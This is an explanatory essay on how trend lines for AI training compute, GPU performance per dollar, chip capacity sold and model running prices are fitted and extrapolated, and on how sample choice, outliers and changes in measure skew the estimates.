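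For trends that nobody understands, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend that has lasted *t* years has a probability of *x* / (*t* + *x*) of ending within the next *x* years. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years before he wrote, so the rule gave a 22% chance that it would end within the next two years.

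The rule is a reasonable check on the assumption that a trend will change right away, but it is a weak basis for a forecast. In late 2002, clock speeds had been rising rapidly for nearly 14 years, so the rule would have put the chance of that rise ending within two years at about 13%. Anyone who had looked at the power figures should have put it much higher. The rule's estimate also depends on when the trend began, which for AI is a matter of opinion. Alexander himself regards the rule as a fallback for people who reject the available models of how AI progress works.

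## Training compute: the 2018 line and its successors

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. OpenAI published a widely quoted trend line for it in 2018, and researchers have since refitted the trend with more data and different rules for choosing models. Nearly all found exponential growth, but their estimates of the doubling time range from about three months to more than two years.

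### OpenAI's chart

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The first version gave 3.5 months, which AI Impacts and other early readers quoted.

OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, has 15 points. It starts with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The system that used the most compute is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. They made each estimate in two ways where they could. For AlexNet, counting the operations in the network gave 4.7 × 10^17 operations, and multiplying the chips' speed by the training time and an assumed utilisation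 of 33% gave 5.0 × 10^17.

These rules leave out most research. An appendix lists important results that needed little compute, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Training it took less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. The chart is therefore an example of frontier selection based on judgement rather than a fixed rule.

Training compute grew about 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which is 18.2 doublings in 61 months. A line through those two points alone has almost the same slope as the published one, so the published line's value as a forecast depended heavily on whether AlphaGo Zero was typical of where the field was going.

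Amodei and Hernandez accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could last several more years. The table extends the 3.4-month doubling time from AlphaGo Zero to the release dates of three later models and compares the results with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The last column starts from $5 million of hardware, because OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. It assumes that performance per dollar doubles every two years.

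| Model | Release | Operations on the 2018 line | Estimated operations | Ratio (rounded) | Hardware on the 2018 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 300 | $1 billion |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8.5 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^25 | 4,000 | $400 billion |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.3 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^25 | 10,000 | $2 trillion |

The 2018 line overestimated the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest known training run of 2023, by a factor of about 10,000. Errors in the original estimates, which OpenAI aimed to keep within a factor of two or three, cannot explain a gap of that size. The line also implied $2 trillion of hardware for a single model, while OpenAI put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year.

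As with processor clock speeds, the warning sign was in a second quantity, here the cost of compute. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) examined how long such growth could last less than two months after OpenAI's post. As *On AI and Compute* summarises it, the problem he identified was that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest experiments, so companies had to keep raising their budgets. On the assumptions in the table, staying on the line meant multiplying spending by about eight each year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues' *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

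### Three eras and two groups

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022, several times as many as OpenAI's analysis. Each system had to advance the state of the art and meet a further test, such as being historically important or having more than 1,000 citations. The paper divides the period into three eras, each with its own doubling time.

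| Era | Models in the fit | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| September 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The change around 2010 is an ordinary structural break, and its exact date matters little because starting the second era in 2012 instead changes the doubling time by only about a tenth of a month. The "large-scale era", by contrast, runs alongside the regular trend and consists of models, starting with versions of AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as that trend would suggest.

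Sevilla and colleagues separated the groups by comparing the logarithm of each model's compute with the average for models from around the same time. They dropped models more than two standard deviations below the average, which were often from new areas such as poker. They classed models from after 2016 as large-scale if they were at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of the Go program, therefore stayed in the data but not in the main trend.

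Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large models by eye and then chose a threshold to match, 0.76 standard deviations above the average. Lowering it to 0.6 and 0.54 enlarged the group from 20 models to 26 and 32, but its doubling time only rose from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6. The slope is therefore fairly robust to the threshold, but that does not show that the group is separate. In a single bell-shaped population, about 22% of models would be above the 0.76 threshold. Sevilla and colleagues put 19 of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022, or 24%, in the large-scale group, which is close to that share. Their better argument is that a few companies had started spending far more than anyone before, though they write that they are not confident in the distinction.

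They also refitted the period that OpenAI had studied, and then the years after it. The table gives the doubling times in months.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 – December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| December 2017 – February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Both periods together | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

With about twice as many systems, Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 3.7 months for OpenAI's period, close to the original 3.4. All seven large-scale models appeared in the last 27 months of that period, so their high compute values make the fitted line steeper. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI's doubling time was so short mainly because OpenAI pooled two trends. But their results suggest that the short period mattered more, since removing the large models lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5, while adding four more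 years of data lengthens it to 5.7, with or without the large models.

The bottom row shows that pooling the two periods also gives a slower doubling than either period alone, even among regular-scale models. When all models are included, the line for the first period ends near 10^21 operations and the line for the second starts near 5 × 10^19, so a single line is flatter because it spans a 20-fold drop. A different mix of models after 2017 could have caused the drop, but so could noise, since the intervals for the doubling times in the two periods are 2.8–6.2 and 3.3–7.1 months.

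Sevilla and colleagues also changed their rule for including models. They chose models from 2020 onwards by judgement, because recent papers had had little time to collect citations. If they favoured large and famous models, growth in the last two years of the data would look faster than it was.

### Record-setters and the AlphaGo outliers

A single outlier can make steady growth look like fast growth followed by a slowdown. Suppose one model comes out each year and compute grows exactly fourfold a year, doubling every six months, except that the model of year 5 uses 100 times its trend value. A line fitted to years 0 to 5 has a doubling time of 4.1 months, and a line fitted to years 5 to 10 has one of 11.4 months. If an analyst keeps only the record-setting models in the later period, those of years 6, 7 and 8 drop out because they used less compute than the outlier, and the doubling time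 rises to 21 months.

In January 2017, AlphaGo Master used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier model in the dataset. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master that October and held the record until August 2021. In a 2021 analysis summarised by Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled since 2018, with a doubling time of more than two years. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Master. In the later dataset, GPT-3 used slightly less than Master and did not set a record, so an ordinary estimation error can decide which models are included in a trend fitted to record-setters.

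Even a simple comparison of two models depends heavily on the starting point. Compute doubled about every nine months from AlphaGo Zero to Gemini Ultra, but about every six months from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the models that set training-compute records in 2016–2022, both with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With them, there were seven records, a doubling time of 8.5 months and an R² of 0.66. Without them, there were nine records, because four later models that had used less compute than AlphaGo Zero now counted. The doubling time fell to 7.5 months and R² rose to 0.93. The higher R² is a poor reason to exclude the two systems, since removing the points furthest from a line nearly always improves its fit.

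Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap to measure how fragile such fits are. They drew 1,000 samples by picking models at random from the real dataset, with repeats allowed, and fitted a line to each. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, to allow for measurement error. Any given model is missing from roughly a third of the samples, so a slope that depends heavily on one model will vary a lot between them. The 95% interval for the growth of the record was 2-fold to about 40-fold a year with the two AlphaGo systems included, and 2-fold to 4-fold without them. For game-playing systems as a whole, the interval ran from roughly no growth to 13-fold a year, and they concluded that there was no consistent trend.

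The bootstrap is only a partial remedy because it resamples the models already in the dataset. It can't add models that companies kept secret or correct for a biased selection rule. Resampling a finished list of record-setters also leaves out the effect of chance on which models made the list. To include that effect, an analyst would have to resample all the models and pick the records again each time. Whether AlphaGo belongs in the trend would still be a matter of judgement.

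### Epoch AI's later estimates

Several of the paper's authors later founded Epoch AI, which by May 2024 had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98 in 2022. Epoch AI fitted trends to many subsets of the data.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Large-scale models, by the 2022 rule | 2010–2024 | 3.7-fold | 6.4 months |
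| Models in the top 10 at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Top 10, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–2024 | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months |
| Top 10, without them | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months |
| Top 10 language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0-fold | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's main GPT models (five) | GPT series | 10.9-fold | 3.5 months |

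Over two years, the slowest of these rates implies 11-fold growth and the fastest about 120-fold. The fast rate for language models is partly a composition effect. Early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems and grew quickly until they caught up around 2020. After that, the largest language models grew at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier. A forecaster who extended the 9.5-fold rate past 2020 would be assuming that language models kept growing at their catch-up rate.

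Epoch AI redefined the frontier as the models that were among the ten largest to date when they came out. Outliers affect this group less than a list of record-setting models, because an unusually large model takes one of ten places instead of excluding every smaller model released after it. Using the top 5 or the top 20 instead barely changes the slope. But the top 10 becomes more selective as the number of models grows, which could explain part of the gap between 5.3-fold growth at the frontier and 4.1-fold growth among notable models.

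Growth in the frontier data also probably slowed around 2018. Even without the two AlphaGo systems, BIC strongly favours a fit with this slowdown over a single line, though for notable models as a whole it slightly favours the single line. Epoch AI suggests, with little confidence, that early experiments were small for the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

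These reanalyses still support much of what OpenAI argued in 2018. Training compute kept growing exponentially, far faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law, and extrapolating a straight line with a lower slope has predicted it well. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extending these rates from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations. This range is wide, but it includes the estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25.

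The 2024 analysis recommended 4- to 5-fold growth a year as a baseline. Growth at that rate from Gemini Ultra would have reached 4.5–6.4 × 10^26 operations by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. Even starting from Gemini Ultra, growth at the 2018 rate would have reached about 2.4 × 10^27.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, similarly estimates that training compute for language models in the top five has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

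Recent estimates are less direct than those from 2018 because many developers no longer publish enough detail. For models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores. In its tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Newer models also tend to get better scores from the same compute, so the method can overestimate their compute and make the trend too steep.

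A guess based on a company's resources is even weaker evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic used 10^27 operations to train Claude Mythos, and notes that this roughly matches the long-run trend. Greenblatt based the guess on Anthropic's overall compute supply, so it is little evidence that the trend has held.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

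Developers first pre-train a language model to predict large amounts of text. They then post-train it, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until late 2024. New reinforcement learning methods then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

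GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT generation used around 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pre-training if it had followed that pattern.

The largest models were also no longer reliably the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. A forecaster who used the fivefold trend to predict the compute behind the best model would have greatly overestimated it.

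Reinforcement learning typically used 10^23 to 10^24 operations per training run in 2025, The Decoder reported, while xAI's Grok 3 used more than 10^26 in total. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, reinforcement learning would have reached 10^26 in 6 to 15 months. Epoch AI expected its growth to slow at that point to about fourfold a year, in line with total training compute. The tenfold rate, like the early growth of language models, was a period of catching up from a small base.

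AI companies use only part of their compute for final training runs. An analysis by Epoch AI found that these runs took a minority of research and development compute at the three companies it examined, and that experiments used much of the rest. Inference, or running models for users, has also taken a growing share of compute. At OpenAI it used about half of all compute in 2025, up from less than half in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Growth in the compute used for final training runs can therefore slow while a company's total compute keeps growing, or continue while growth in the total slows.

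These changes also make training compute harder to define. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the smaller model's total. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred fit partly because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Reinforcement learning for language models also uses compute to generate the attempts that the models learn from, so this reason for exclusion increasingly applies to the models that the trend is meant to track.

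## Chip performance per dollar: different products on one line

OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute could not last, partly because the price of computing was falling much more slowly than training compute was growing. Analysts have also fitted trend lines to that price, usually as performance per dollar, which is a chip's peak speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) divided by its price. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first built for video games and now also sell for engineering workstations and for the data centres that train and run AI models.

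### The 2022 estimate

For Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu merged two older datasets into a single dataset of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. They measured speed on FP32 calculations, which use 32 bits for each number.

| GPUs in the fit | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
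| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 | 17-fold |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 | 28-fold |
| Best performance per dollar each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 | 10-fold |

The machine-learning GPUs are those researchers used to train well-known models. The older ones offered middling performance per dollar for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu therefore suspect that the faster trend is partly a composition effect, caused by laboratories spending more on top GPUs. With only 26 chips, the difference from the pooled trend is also well within the margin of error. They recommend a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

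Performance per dollar grew more slowly for the best GPUs than for GPUs as a whole. Over 15 years, the two slopes imply 34-fold growth for the best and 68-fold for all GPUs, so the lead of the best over the average halved. The pooled line would therefore overestimate the gains for a buyer who always picks the best value.

None of these fits separates gaming cards from data-centre chips, although their prices differ greatly. In September 2022 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a list price of $1,599, and the H100, a data-centre chip that cost about $30,000 the following year. Epoch AI lists their FP32 speeds as 83 and 67 trillion operations per second. The gaming card is 23 times as fast per dollar, a gap equal to 11 years of progress on the pooled line. Data-centre customers pay for larger memory, fast links between chips and reliability, none of which counts towards FP32 speed.

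With gaps this large, even a gradual change in the mix of products can change the slope of the trend line. Suppose performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years in every product class, but is always 20 times higher for gaming cards than for data-centre chips. If data-centre chips rise steadily from 10% to 40% of new models over 15 years, a single line fitted to all the chips gives a doubling time of 3.2 years.

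### Number formats and matrix units

Neural networks work well with imprecise numbers, so chip designers have added faster, less precise formats. Nvidia introduced hardware support for 16-bit numbers (FP16) in 2016 and tensor cores, which are dedicated to multiplying matrices, in 2017. Each of the first tensor cores could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

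Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about 8 times as fast as FP32 on the same chip. On the H100 it is about 15 times as fast. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the speeds of seven Nvidia data-centre chips, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Release | FP32 | 16-bit on tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
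| K20X | November 2012 | 3.9 | – |
| M40 | November 2015 | 6.8 | – |
| P100 | April 2016 | 11 | – |
| V100 | June 2017 | 16 | 120 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 19 | 310 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 67 | 990 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 62 | 2,200 |

If an analyst uses FP32 speed for chips through the P100 and tensor-core speed from the V100 onwards, performance jumps 11-fold in 14 months. FP32 speed alone rose about 1.5-fold. The V100 cost far less than 11 times as much as the P100, so performance per dollar also jumps.

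A single line through this spliced series has a doubling time of 1.15 years and an R² of 0.94. The line through the FP32 column has a doubling time of 2.7 years and an R² of 0.95, so readers can't tell from R² that the spliced series changes its measure halfway. Allowing for a one-off step in 2017 lengthens the spliced series' doubling time to 1.75 years. The estimated step is about sevenfold, close to the 7.5-fold difference between the V100's two speeds. Extended over ten years, the plain line gives growth of about 420-fold, and the line with a step gives about 50-fold.

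The jump was a real gain for anyone whose software could use 16-bit arithmetic, but it can't keep recurring, because designers can halve the length of a 16-bit number only four more times before they reach a single bit.

Using the same number format throughout can also mislead. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FP32 for consistency, but notes that newer GPUs often support faster formats. Nvidia no longer designs its leading chips around FP32. The B200 is slightly slower than the H100 in that format but more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. FP32 comparisons can also rank chips wrongly. Epoch AI found in 2023 that AMD's RX 7900 XTX gaming card had the best FP32 performance per dollar, yet the RTX 4090 was about ten times better value in a 4-bit format.

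How a chip's 16-bit speed compares with its 32-bit speed also depends on the product. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu discarded the 16-bit speeds of 20 GPUs because they were about 60 times slower than the same chips' 32-bit speeds, which looked like an error. Many of them may have been correct, because Nvidia's GeForce 10 gaming cards ran 16-bit arithmetic at 1/64 of their 32-bit speed.

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid mixing product classes by studying only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 102 models released between 2007 and 2025. They criticise "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, because it compares speeds in different formats. However, their own 16-bit series uses FP32 speeds for pre-2016 chips and switches to tensor-core speeds in 2017, so its growth rate of 62% a year also includes a one-off jump. Epoch AI, which puts tensor-core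 speeds in a separate series and covers more manufacturers, finds that 16-bit performance grows 36% a year.

The spliced series describes what Nvidia's customers experienced, and Del Sozzo and colleagues defend it for that reason. Using it to forecast, however, means assuming that improvements as large as the tensor core will keep arriving at the same rate.

### Memory bandwidth and the price paid

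Peak speed matters only if the chip can get data fast enough. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory for each word or part of a word it generates. Its speed is therefore often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, doubling about every two years, while bandwidth per dollar grew 8% a year, doubling every nine years.

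However, a measure that includes memory can also grow faster than one that doesn't. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of chips' performance at running AI models that also covers memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, compared with 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations.

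The price is uncertain too. Datasets usually record a launch price, but gaming cards often sold for far more during the shortage of 2020–21, the last years of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data. Companies that buy thousands of data-centre chips negotiate prices privately. Some analysts also include the rest of the server, as Epoch AI did in an earlier estimate that divided the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight.

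In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the launch price of each year's top-performing data-centre GPU rose 23% a year, compared with 15% for all data-centre GPUs. The top chips' speed grew faster than average, but their speed per dollar grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year more slowly.

### Estimates since 2023

Epoch AI now weights chips by how much companies spend on them. It divides the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them, covering 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision leaves its measured performance unchanged.

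A single trend line fitted to data from 2023 to 2025 puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. But growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Over two years, performance per dollar would grow 1.1-fold at the early rate, fourfold at the later rate and 2.2-fold at the fitted rate.

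Almost all of this growth comes from changes in the mix of chips, since each chip's performance per dollar barely changed. The estimate is still valid for what the average dollar buys, but the forecast depends on when the next generation arrives. The 12 quarters include only one full changeover, from the H100 to Blackwell, so the published interval probably understates the uncertainty.

The mix of sellers also affects the average. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e appeared to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If Google's share of spending rose, the average would improve without any chip getting better or cheaper.

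### Matched-model and hedonic price indices

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to measure the price of computers. One solution is a matched-model index, which compares the price of each model only with its own earlier price. For models on sale in both periods,

change in log index = average of (log *p*ₜ − log *p*ₜ₋₁),

where *p*ₜ is a model's price in period *t*. A change in the mix of products cannot by itself create a trend in this index. But the index also misses any improvement that arrives with a new model, unless sellers cut the prices of old models to match.

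A matched-model index, which compares prices for the same chip over time, would leave out most of the progress in AI chips. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, its performance per dollar rose by about 8% a year, compared with 49% for the average dollar spent on AI chips. A full matched-model index would need better price data, because Epoch AI assumes a constant price for nearly every other chip.

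A hedonic index handles new models by estimating how much buyers pay for each characteristic. With one characteristic *x*, such as speed, the regression is

log *p* = *a* + *β* log *x* + *δ*ₜ + error,

where *β* measures how price rises with speed among chips sold at the same time, and *δ*ₜ captures how much cheaper or dearer a chip of given speed is in period *t*. With natural logarithms, the price index is e^(*δ*ₜ − *δ*₀). Andrew Court applied the idea to cars in 1939. In 1967 Gregory Chow, who also devised the test for structural breaks, used it for computers, with memory size and speed as characteristics. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted a hedonic computer index, developed with IBM, in the mid-1980s.

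If *β* is 1, the index is the price per unit of speed. Otherwise the two can differ a lot. Suppose a chip costs $10,000, and two years later a chip four times as fast costs $20,000. Performance per dollar has doubled, but if *β* is 0.7, the faster chip would have cost about $26,400 at the start, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by only 24%.

For GPUs, a hedonic regression could include FP32 speed, tensor-core speed, memory and bandwidth, plus a separate intercept for each product class. Tensor cores would then count for as much as buyers were willing to pay for them. But these characteristics improve together, so a few dozen chips with uncertain prices are too few to separate their effects. The coefficients would also partly reflect Nvidia's profit margins, because the company has market power.

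### Total computing capacity sold

The total computing power of new AI chips grows with both spending and performance per dollar. Epoch AI measures this total in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit operations. The choice of number format affects the figures for older chips. Google's TPU v4, for example, counts as 14% of an H100 in 8-bit operations but would count as 28% in 16-bit operations.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

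In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a single line to sales since 2022. The line rose 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Both the sixfold and the 2.5-fold rates fall outside that interval, which reflects uncertainty about the slope but is calculated as if all the data shared one slope.

According to the estimates behind that line, companies sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. Extending the single line from there gives 42 million in the third quarter of 2027, while growth of 2.5-fold a year gives 24 million. A forecaster who extended the sixfold rate from the end of 2023 would have predicted about 12 million for the third quarter of 2025, three times the estimated figure.

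The January data also changed coverage partway through, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei included only from 2024. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect on the growth rate because it estimated that the three companies made less than 10% of production at the start of 2024, but its table shows them with about 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of that year. Over the 15 quarters to September 2025, a trend line fitted to all the sales rises 3.9-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for Nvidia's and Google's sales alone. Adding the incomplete final quarter of 2025 lowers the rate for all sales to 3.4-fold, close to the published rate.

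Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It may also be a lull between chip generations, since the sales data end before Nvidia recorded any revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

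## The price of running a model: one rate of decline or many

Better chips are only one reason AI models have become cheaper to run. Developers also make models smaller, write more efficient software and compete for customers. Most charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and charge more for the output the model generates than for the input a customer sends. Published estimates of how fast these prices fall range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because analysts measure different prices.

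### The tenfold-a-year claim

The best-known figure comes from Appenzeller (2024) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated in *Welcome to LLMflation* that the cost of a language model of equivalent performance falls tenfold every year. He measured performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found the cheapest model in each month that scored at least 42%. In November 2021 only GPT-3 scored that high, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, reached the same score for $0.06, a thousandth of the price.

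The price of running a model that scores 83%, a score GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year. A line falling tenfold a year runs close to both series on Appenzeller's chart.

Appenzeller acknowledged weaknesses in the method. Developers may have trained models on MMLU questions, on purpose or by accident. Some scores came from tests in which the model saw worked examples first. The search covered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it may have missed cheaper ones. He called the future rate of decline "very hard to predict", because several causes had lowered prices and some of them, such as storing a model's parameters in fewer bits, might not continue.

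The price of the best model had not fallen. In late 2024, OpenAI's leading model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

### The cheapest model above a threshold

Epoch AI applied the same idea to six benchmarks in 2025 and found rates of decline from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Its method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold. Each threshold is the score of a model that set a record on that benchmark.
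2. Go through the models that reach the threshold in order of release, and keep each one that is cheaper than all the earlier ones.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the kept prices.
4. Report the slope if the line has at least four points.

The prices are averages that give input tokens three times the weight of output tokens. One of the thresholds is GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and six models remain after the second step.

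| Release | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls about 40-fold a year, but the price fell unevenly. It dropped 12-fold in the week between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku and hardly moved in the last seven months.

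Changing the threshold can change the rate enormously. The next table gives the slopes for two of the benchmarks, calculated from Epoch AI's data.

| Benchmark | Threshold | First model to reach it | Points | Annual price decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | GPT-3 | 9 | 12-fold |
| MMLU | 68% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 9-fold |
| MMLU | 86% | GPT-4 | 5 | 16-fold |
| MMLU | 87% | GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 36-fold |
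| GPQA Diamond | 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | 43-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 46-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | 880-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 250-fold |

Raising the GPQA threshold from 50% to 53% makes the decline 19 times as fast, though the change is about the same size as the standard error of a GPQA score, which Epoch AI puts at about three percentage points. The 53% series has four points over seven months: GPT-4o at $7.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 and Phi 4 at $0.12. Without Phi 4, the annual decline is 31-fold.

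Phi 4 scored exactly 53%. If it had scored one percentage point lower, the series would have continued with DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the trend through its five data points would have been a decline of about 150-fold a year instead of 880-fold. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the 880-fold slope runs from a 1.7-fold annual price increase to a more than millionfold annual decrease.

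The model that sets a record is usually an expensive flagship, so short series start at a high price. Cheaper models that match it often follow within months, and fitting a line to only those months converts a one-time drop into an annual rate. Longer series also include the slower decline that follows.

The second step also hides periods when prices stop falling, because only a new low adds a point. Prices in the GPT-4 series fell an average of 27-fold a year between the first and last points, compared with 43-fold for the fitted line.

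Epoch AI found that the fastest trends all began after January 2024. When it excluded earlier prices, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and rates generally rose even for scores that models had first reached before 2024. It saw this as evidence that price declines had sped up, though it was less sure that the fastest ones would last. Part of the increase may come from using a shorter price series.

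Epoch AI wrote in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that if the trends held, any existing capability would soon be very cheap. Extending the 40-fold decline from Phi 4's price gives about $0.001 per million tokens for GPT-4-level science answers in March 2026. That month, Du collected the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The lowest input price for a model of any quality was $0.01 per million tokens, so the extrapolation was at least ten times too low after 15 months.

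### From tokens to benchmark costs

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer, which makes price per token a poor measure of their total cost. An alternative is to record the cost of running each model on the benchmark.

WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks. Using models released since 2023, its developers recorded the lowest cost per task in each month for every accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points. Monthly records give periods without a new low their proper weight. The developers then divided each accuracy level's series by its starting cost and fitted one line to all the series.

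The headline result is that the cost of a given score halves roughly every two months, or falls 65-fold a year. But the rate depends on the method used to fit the line. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the errors in log cost, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or 33-fold a year. Minimising the errors in the dates instead gives 1.7 months, or about 146-fold a year. The two-month figure comes from Deming regression, a compromise that allows for errors in both.

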